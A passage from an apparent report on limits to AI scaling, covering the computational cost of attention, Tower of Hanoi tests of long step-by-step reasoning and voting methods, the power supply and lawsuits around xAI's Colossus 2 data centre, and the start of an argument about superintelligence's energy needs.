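At x = 13.8 these four terms add up to 548, less than a thousandth of the correct value. Each further term also multiplies the size of the table by the head size. With a head size of 128, the cubic term alone needs 128⁴ numbers, or 268 million per head, about as many as the keys and values of a million tokens contain. Merging duplicate entries would reduce this several-fold. So a linear method that imitates sharp softmax attention over a million tokens with a plain Taylor series loses its advantage by the cubic term.

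State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also summarise all the text so far in a state of fixed size. They update the state with each token, and learned rules determine how quickly old content fades. A fixed state must eventually lose something because it can hold only a limited number of bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so a model that can repeat any million tokens word for word needs at least 17 million bits, or about 2 MB. The tables of a linear-attention model with the shape of Llama 3 70B hold 84 million numbers, or 168 MB at two bytes each, which is more than enough by this measure.

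The practical capacity is much smaller, because the model has to retrieve each item. A table for keys of 128 numbers can store at most 128 items without interference, and only if their keys are all at right angles. With a million keys pointing in random directions, the combined interference would be about 88 times as strong as the item the model is looking for. Trained models do much better than this, since they can overwrite old entries and ignore filler. But they have to decide what to keep before they know what the user will ask, whereas a model with full attention keeps everything and searches it when the question arrives. Deciding in advance might work well for summarizing a long novel, but probably not for finding the ninth digit of an account number on page 212.

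Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and a fixed-size state in the others. If one layer in four uses full attention, attention at a million tokens takes 4.7 times as much computation as the parameters, instead of 19 times, and the KV cache shrinks to a quarter of its size. The full-attention layers can still look up any token exactly, but there are fewer of them, which matters when one lookup depends on the result of another. Attention computation also still grows quadratically, so this hybrid does as much of it on two million tokens as the original model does on one million.

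| Design | Attention work per token at 1 million tokens (parameters = 1) | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, with or without FlashAttention | 19 | nothing |
| Hybrid, one full layer in four | 4.7 | exact lookup in most layers |
| Sparse, best 2,048 tokens | 0.18 | tokens that the scoring ranks too low |
| Sliding window of 4,096 | 0.08 | direct access to anything older |
| Linear attention in every layer | 0.002 | sharp weights, exact recall |

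The table gives operation counts, not measured speeds, for the example model with the settings described above. Speed also depends on memory traffic.

### Accuracy over long contexts

Full attention lets a model reach every token, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use a long text well. The softmax weights add up to 1 however many tokens share them. If the right token scores 10 and every other token scores 0, the right token gets 96% of the weight among a thousand tokens but only 2% among a million. The model can learn to compensate by producing larger scores, but few training texts are a million tokens long.

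Near-matches draw more attention away from the right token than filler does. If ten other tokens score only 3 points below the right token, the right token keeps 67% of the attention weight. If the text is ten times longer and has a hundred such tokens, it keeps 17%. An archive of a hundred similar contracts is therefore harder to search for a termination date than a single contract of the same length with only one such date. Accidental matches make an enlarged datastore harder to search in the same way.

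This kind of loss does not come from the n² operations and would be just as large on a computer with unlimited arithmetic. Sparse attention might even reduce it, since a token that the scoring network excludes takes no weight from the others. That works only if the network can tell the right token from its near-matches, and a small scoring head has less information to use than the 64 full ones.

### Why quadratic cost is a price

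The computation required for attention grows with the square of the input length, but this is not a hard limit in any of the usual senses. The lower bounds rest on conjectures and apply to algorithms that must be accurate on every possible input, which no developer needs. Designs that use less computation exist, though each has a known weakness. A model needs quadratic attention to look up anything exactly, at any distance, without advance planning, but developers can choose how many layers use it.

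The cost of attention also falls over time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget covers a context about 3.2 times as long each year, because the compute attention needs grows with the square of the context length. In two years, a ten-million-token document would cost what a one-million-token document costs now.

Memory could become the limit first, because the KV cache of that longer document would be ten times as large and memory has been getting more expensive. For many uses, the model could instead fetch three passages from a datastore and read only those, which takes about a ten-thousandth of the work of reading a million tokens. The model then depends on the search to find the right passages, the same problem sparse attention has at a finer scale.

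## Tower of Hanoi tests of long step-by-step reasoning

More efficient attention would let a model work with longer texts, but many tasks also require a long chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that require such chains in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and found that accuracy fell to about zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Critics blamed the test, and later experiments have settled much of the dispute.

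### The puzzles and the collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the n − 1 discs above it have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

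In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding forward into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. Each red checker must pass each blue one, which takes n² jumps, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) counts another 2n slides. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

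| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | from 7 or 8 discs (127–255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 checkers per colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues made the puzzles harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones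 both kinds scored about zero.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the collapse they wrote less, even though most were far from their token limit. The number of moves also didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Claude was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

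### The objections

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the output limit caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, a list for 12 discs takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But the collapse had already begun at eight discs, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. His evidence was a set of outputs posted on Twitter in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". This might explain why the models reasoned less on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves required. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the sizes above 12 discs.

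Lawsen was right that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that, under these constraints, a two-person boat can carry at most three pairs across and a three-person boat at most five. The Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also removed these cases. The collapse at three pairs remains, since the models had a two-person boat and that puzzle is solvable with one.

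The most important objection concerns the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one proves little, and that they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two tasks do measure different abilities, because a model can write a correct program and still be unable to carry out a thousand steps without a mistake.

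Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that the models struggled to execute the solution rather than to plan it. The same experiment on Checker Jumping is less informative because the algorithm in that prompt was a trial-and-error search, so a model following it would still have had to explore dead ends.

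Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, praised the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He argued that this is why we have computers, and said that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957.

### Why a model has to write down its steps

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long chains of reasoning, but it applies mainly to models that answer immediately. Current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a lot of arithmetic in parallel, but it needs the previous layer's output before it can start. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it can do only about 80 rounds of dependent work before it produces a token. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps seems to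 need more rounds as the number of swaps grows.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can compute no more than a circuit with a fixed number of layers, in which each gate can test whether most of its inputs are on. Their proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have limited precision. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside it. Theorists believe that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

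Written steps remove this restriction. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of steps, they can carry out any computation.

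These theorems don't explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. The next move follows from the current position by a simple rule, and the models wrote out every move, so they had the intermediate steps that the theory requires. The positive result also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them or that a trained model will get each step right.

### How errors add up

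If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes s steps with probability pˢ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Its chance of completing a million steps is less than one in 10⁴³⁴.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
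| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost never | almost never |

Adding one disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. With each added disc, a 90% success rate falls to 81%, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. This looks like a sudden collapse even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at nine discs. The same rate puts the typical first error near move 100, about where Shojaee and colleagues found it for ten discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea more directly by numbering ten discs in random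 order, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and asking for only the first part of the move list. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues doubt this explanation. They ran R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed, with one disc fewer than before. But if a model ranks a wrong move first, removing the randomness makes it write that move every time. A better argument for their view is that Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10. If that difference is systematic, the error rate isn't constant.

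Accumulated rare slips don't explain the failures on River Crossing, because a model would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail 95% of the time on an 11-move puzzle. The player has to search for a safe sequence of crossings, and the models were bad at this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training data contain few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs.

### A million steps without an error

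Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no long reasoning. The researchers, most of them at Cognizant, split the task into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. Each call receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy: on every other move, shift the smallest disc one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which both go into the next call. No call has to read the thousands of earlier moves, and the error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of discs grew.

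Splitting the task does not prevent errors from accumulating, but it lets the system correct them by voting. The system asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all go to a single rival answer, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes reduces errors to about one in a million steps, which gives a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without an error. A lead of three reduces errors to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

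The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a second call is unlikely to repeat the first call's mistake. To make independence more likely, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers usually signaled confusion, and about one in ten was wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept proposing the same illegal move.

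The run took at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest answer in the first round had 256 tokens, so the model wrote roughly 800 million tokens or more, nearly 80 times as many as the list of moves alone requires. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that comes to at least $1,600, plus the cost of reading the prompts, for a list that an ordinary program prints in seconds.

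The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s × log s. This holds only if each call handles very few moves. When a call handles many, two answers rarely agree completely, so matching votes become scarce. By the researchers' formula, at 99.9% accuracy, 10,000 moves per call would cost about 22,000 times as much as one move per call.

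The method therefore depends on features of the Tower of Hanoi that many tasks lack. A short description of the current position contains everything needed for the next step, and each step has one correct answer, so the system can count matching votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves. In a small experiment on multiplication, they had the model divide up the problem too, and with enough votes it reached their 95% target on six-digit numbers. Writing a long program or a legal argument is harder to divide, because an early choice may turn out to be wrong only many pages later.

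### Where voting fails, and results from 2026

Voting can fail even on a puzzle with clear steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested newer models on Checker Jumping. The models made one move per call, and the prompt included a rule that determines good moves without search. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle.

| Checkers per colour | Moves | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
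|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The number of moves can't explain the third column, since voting works with 16 checkers and fails with 15. GPT-5.2 hardly ever made a mistake at most steps, but at a few it was wrong more than half the time. Usually it miscounted, adding a checker to a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new board. Voting makes errors at such steps more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time.

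To reduce errors, Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagree. The system then combines predictions made from the current position and the one before it, because the model may miscount a board from one starting position but get it right when it starts one move earlier. For 17 checkers this took about 44 million tokens, 21 times as many as plain voting. Different models failed at different steps, so combining several models might take fewer tokens. Numbering the checkers might also help, but the researchers didn't test it.

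*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle and models as strong as GPT-5 Pro, and it also reports collapses as the puzzles grow. *REPOT* (2026) let models write programs to solve the four puzzles of the Apple study. GPT-5.4 mini solved 86.3% of the test cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 81.7%. These rates rose to 95.0% and 88.0% when the system could repair a faulty solution. Writing programs thus avoids most of the collapse, though some failures remain. Both papers came out between March and May 2026, so they don't cover the models released since the summer.

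### Limits of the problem, the test and the models

No solver, whether an AI, a person or an ordinary computer, can list the moves for n discs in fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 steps. At one move per second, 64 discs would take 585 billion years, but eight discs need only 255 moves, which is well within practical reach.

The test was flawed because it included River Crossing puzzles that had no solution and Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose move lists exceeded the token limit. It also didn't let models use programs. That restriction is reasonable in a test of execution, but it makes the results a poor guide to what AI systems can do in practice, because most systems in use can run code. METR, for example, measures time horizons on tasks in which models can use tools and correct their mistakes.

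The remaining limit is in the models. On the Tower of Hanoi, it was a small error rate per move. Calling this a failure of reasoning overstates it, since a weaker model made a million correct moves once the system checked each one by voting. More calls can reduce such errors, so they are a bottleneck rather than a hard limit. Miscounted rows of checkers are harder to fix, because more votes don't help if they go to the same wrong answer. The best evidence for a real weakness in reasoning is the failure on River Crossing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Neither the output limit nor accumulated slips can explain that failure. It shows what the models of early 2025 could not do, but the theory of transformers gives no reason why later models should fail too.

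## Powering a one-gigawatt data centre: Colossus 2

Voting over repeated calls makes a model more reliable, but every extra call takes processors and electricity. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. One of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and put in a division called SpaceXAI. The company had most of a gigawatt of computers running there less than 16 months after it began clearing land, with little or no power from the grid. Instead, it burned gas in turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and a lawsuit over them is still in progress.

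### From cleared land to 946 megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so counting the cooling units outside a data centre gives an estimate of how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI counts them in satellite images and compares the estimate with permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the timeline below. The power figures are for the computers alone, without cooling.

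| Date | Stage | Processors | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | land clearing | none | none | none |
| October 2025 | first cluster | 110,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | second cluster | 220,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | next expansion | 440,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | third building | not given | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

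The processors are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin. The June figures work out to 2.15 kilowatts and about $81,000 per processor, including a share of the surrounding servers and buildings.

Musk gives higher numbers. Heffernan's *SpaceX* reports that on 25 September Musk counted 550,000 processors at Colossus 2 and announced three more batches of 220,000 by late December. That would make about 1.2 million, some of them in new buildings in Southaven, Mississippi, and at 2.15 kilowatts each they would need 2.6 GW. In January 2026 he said the site had reached 1 GW, but a satellite image from Epoch AI showed cooling for only 350 MW, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports. His processor count may therefore include some that the site can't yet power or cool.

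### From the power station to the chip

Electricity reaches a chip through several pieces of equipment, and a data centre can't open until all of them work.

1. A power station generates the electricity.
2. Transformers raise the voltage, and a transmission line carries the power to the area. Losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, and a higher voltage needs less current for the same power. Ten times the voltage therefore cuts the losses to a hundredth.
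3. At a substation near the data centre, other transformers lower the voltage again.
4. Inside the building, power supplies lower it further, to about one volt at the chip. A chip that uses 1,000 watts takes in about 1,000 amperes. Batteries cover short interruptions.
5. Chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat.

| Equipment | Usual wait | At Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | over five years for some models | five on order |
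| Turbines made from aircraft engines | about two years until the data centre runs | eight in the permanent plant |
| Turbines on trailers | months | first ones running by October 2025 |
| Grid connection | about seven years for 100 MW in Northern Virginia | 21 months after land clearing |
| Large transformers | two to three years | unknown |
| Cooling | varies | under six months for the first large array |

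The seven-year figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as reported in Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn*. The article also gives an estimate for aircraft engines by the research firm Rystad Energy, and reports that Mitsubishi Power, a large turbine maker, has sold its production until 2031. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* cites an Oak Ridge report for the five-year wait. The transformer figure is a rough one for 2025.

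Developers work on all of this in parallel, so the opening date depends on the slowest item. For a company that relies on the grid, that is usually the grid connection. A company that generates its own power can avoid that wait, provided it also avoids the queue for large turbines.

### The turbines in Southaven

When xAI planned its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, utilities told it that power would take years. xAI brought in mobile gas generators and started the first processors four months after they arrived, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. For Colossus 2, it bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, parked turbines on trailers there, and ran power lines to Memphis.

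By the end of 2025 the site had 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a capacity of about 1,300 MW. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators had found 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. That is nearly twice what the computers needed in June. Cooling accounts for part of the difference, and a plant without grid backup also needs spare turbines in case some break down.

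Mississippi's environmental regulator let the company run the turbines for up to a year without air permits because they were on trailers. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. It estimated in its complaint that the 27 turbines it knew of could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, though the court has made no finding on these figures. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In June the US Justice Department took the company's side and argued that a shutdown would threaten national security.

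Neither argument has ended the case. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, lists two rulings from October 2026, one against the Justice Department and one against the company's motion to dismiss. In the second, Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines while the case continues.

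The company plans to replace the trailers with 41 permanent turbines that can produce about 1.2 GW. Mississippi's permit board approved these unanimously in March (Stribling, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*) and upheld the permit after a hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company is supposed to remove the temporary turbines in stages, but News From The States reports that the regulator has allowed 13 of them to stay beyond the original 12 months.

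### The grid connection

By 1 December 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said that the line would bring "almost a gigawatt", but Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, notes that TVA confirmed neither this figure nor how much power was available at once. The only official figure is a minimum from August, when TVA's board approved a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" for a customer that its press release (TVA, 2026) doesn't name. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites a Memphis newspaper's report that the customer was a SpaceXAI affiliate and that the company would build the lines and transformers itself. If Musk is right, the site will take the equivalent of about a quarter of the 4,120 MW of new capacity that TVA is building.

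Only 15 weeks passed between the board's approval and the connection. Transformers usually take longer than that to arrive, so SpaceXAI probably ordered its own well before it knew it could use them.

The permanent turbines and a full gigawatt from TVA would supply about 2.2 GW, less than the 2.6 GW that 1.2 million processors would draw before counting cooling. If Musk's processor count is right, the company will need to keep the temporary turbines for longer, get a larger grid supply, or install the five large turbines it has ordered, which would add 1.9 GW.

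### The cost of electricity and the cost of waiting

A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a round figure for a large customer, that electricity costs about $530 million a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 implies about $38 billion of equipment and buildings per gigawatt, or $7.6 billion a year over an assumed working life of five years.

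| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.26 billion | 3% |
| $60 | $0.53 billion | 6% |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | 12% |
| $240 | $2.10 billion | 22% |

If the price of electricity doubled from $60 to $120, the total yearly cost would rise by only 6 or 7%. TVA's new rate for data centres, which Nashville Scene reports will be about 10% higher on average, would add less than 1%. The table leaves out staff, maintenance and the power for cooling. Including staff and maintenance would make electricity's share smaller, while including cooling would make it larger.

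Waiting costs far more. Leaving the equipment idle for a month wastes about $630 million of its working life, more than a year's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so a month's delay at 1 GW costs at least $830 million in sales. Rental income may be higher. According to Heffernan, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors, which is $47 million a year per megawatt if each draws 2.15 kilowatts. Revenue isn't profit, and a late data centre still earns money once it opens, but by then its processors are closer to being out of date.

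The same arithmetic explains why SpaceXAI used gas turbines instead of waiting for TVA, which would have delayed the first cluster by about 13 months. On Epoch AI's timeline, the computers that ran in the meantime were equivalent to 640 MW running for a full year, worth $6–8 billion at Cleanview's rates. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy gas turbines for about $2.9 billion, and it can use these for years. Fines have little effect at this scale. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that Mississippi sought about $6.1 million in penalties from the company for starting to build at three sites before it had stormwater permits. Colossus 2 would earn that in under six hours at Cleanview's lower rate. An injunction against the turbines would cost far more, because the site had almost no other source of power until December.

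Developers can therefore afford expensive electricity, and they will pay extra to get it sooner. A more energy-efficient chip helps them mainly because they can run more computing on the same power connection, with a lower electricity bill as a secondary benefit.

### World demand and the Texas queue

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030. These totals are equivalent to constant loads of 55 GW and 108 GW, so the world would add about 11 GW a year. In the United States, data centres use 4–5% of all electricity. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, projects 9–17% by 2030, according to Gaffney. The upper end is almost twice the lower, a wide range for a utility that has to decide now what to build.

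The table below lists some of the largest US sites. Except for the Colossus 2 row, its figures come from Epoch AI's database, as reported by Heffernan and by Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

| Site | Running in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 5,000 MW |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
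| Amazon Project Rainier, Indiana | 910 MW | not given |
| Stargate (Oracle, for OpenAI), Texas | 618 MW | two more buildings |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | not given | 2,263 MW by May 2028 |

The four sites with a figure for running capacity total 4.1 GW. By comparison, large customers were requesting 474 GW of connections to the Texas grid in August 2026, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. If these customers drew the full 474 GW all year, they would use about 4,150 TWh, over four times the IEA's projection for all the world's data centres in 2030.

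Most of the requested load will never be built. The head of Texas's utility commission has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A request costs little compared with a year's delay, so developers have reason to file several for the same project and build wherever power comes first. A 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose duplicates, prove that they control a site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, accepted 362 projects totalling 191.8 GW for its first group study and left out 373 totalling over 300 GW. The accepted requests alone add up to twice the state's record demand.

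### The Texas pause of August 2026

On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT had to check that each project was ready to build before it could study how much power the project could have. On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*). He also wanted data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure that serves them, so that households wouldn't have to.

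Opposition to data centres had grown in both parties over water, pollution and grid reliability. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. The permit agency still resumed normal work on 16 November, before the audit finished, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) and Kern. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site.

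As of early December, the audit was due on the 10th and the utility commission was to meet on the 17th. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has pledged a moratorium. The permit freeze lasted eight weeks, but a moratorium that stays in place until new laws pass could last much longer. Even a developer with money and turbines can avoid a moratorium only by building in another state.

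### Whether power is slowing construction

Many claims of a power shortage come from companies that sell turbines or banks that finance them, so measured delays are better evidence. The IEA gives a delay of seven years for Northern Virginia. In Loughton, England, Soha reports that Microsoft withdrew as the main tenant of a project in October 2026 because the local network could not supply enough power before the 2030s. Colossus 2 had to wait 21 months for the grid. Gaffney describes power as the constraint on AI companies across the United States, and these cases support that for companies that depend on the grid in a crowded region.

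The pace of construction suggests that power is not yet the main constraint on the largest developers. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If power were already the main constraint, the doubling time should be getting longer. But this trend reflects only the fastest builder, so smaller companies could be stuck in queues for power without affecting it.

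Satellite images of Colossus 2 allow a rough check on which equipment came last. In September 2025 the site had cooling for 200 MW, but the company had not fully connected its turbines. It finished connecting them by mid-October, so a lack of power may have delayed the first cluster by up to six weeks. In January 2026 the site had turbines for 495 MW and cooling for 350 MW. In June Epoch AI estimated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of computers and the turbines about 900 MW. On-site gas power therefore kept up with the rest of the project.

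Other developers are copying the method. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer, and he mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. For Starbase, SpaceX has proposed 4.3 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Their maker, Bloom Energy, already has about $20 billion of unfilled orders, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bloom Energy Booms On SpaceX’s $24 Billion Data Center Plans* (2026). Developers who choose fuel cells to avoid the wait for turbines may therefore still have to wait. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that SpaceX has also begun to make turbine blades itself.

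Flexible demand could help without new power stations. A utility builds its grid for the few hours of highest demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. If a 1 GW data centre switched off for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, it would lose $100–120 million in revenue at Cleanview's rates, far less than it would lose by waiting a month. Texas already requires new large customers to accept disconnection in an emergency. Training runs suit this best because the software saves its progress and can resume later. A service with users waiting for answers would have to redirect their requests to another site.

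Batteries can carry a data centre through some of those hours, but something else has to generate the energy they store. They can also smooth out swings in power demand that are specific to AI training. Thousands of processors calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their demand can swing by up to 90% within seconds or less, according to slides by Tesla (2025). At 1 GW, that is like switching a large power station on and off. Tesla claims that its batteries remove at least 70% of the variation, but it sells them and has the same chief executive as SpaceX.

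Building abroad is a less certain remedy. It works where a country has spare power and lets developers connect quickly, but neither Northern Virginia nor the part of England around Loughton can offer that.

So far, power has affected where and how the largest companies build more than how fast they build. SpaceX now plans a much bigger step, about 13 GW in 2027, which is more than the IEA's projection implies for the whole world in an average year. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think this is possible. They count 3.6 GW under construction and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. To power 13 GW the way it powered Colossus 2, SpaceX would need more than seven plants the size of the temporary one in Southaven. It would have to find turbines while manufacturers are sold out for years, and find places that will accept them after a year of protests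 and lawsuits. A delay of several months seems more likely than not, but SpaceX could still end 2027 with several times the power it has now.

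## The argument that superintelligence would need too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate that a system three times as capable as a human brain would draw about 970,000 GW on present-day chips. That is 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, and far more than the 13 GW that SpaceX plans to add in 2027. They base the figure on the energy needed to simulate each cell of a brain, so the argument depends on whether an intelligent machine has to do anything similar.

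### The calculation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × f × G × s

f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain to do the same work, G is the number of brains to match, and s is the margin by which the machine should surpass them. The paper uses the following values.

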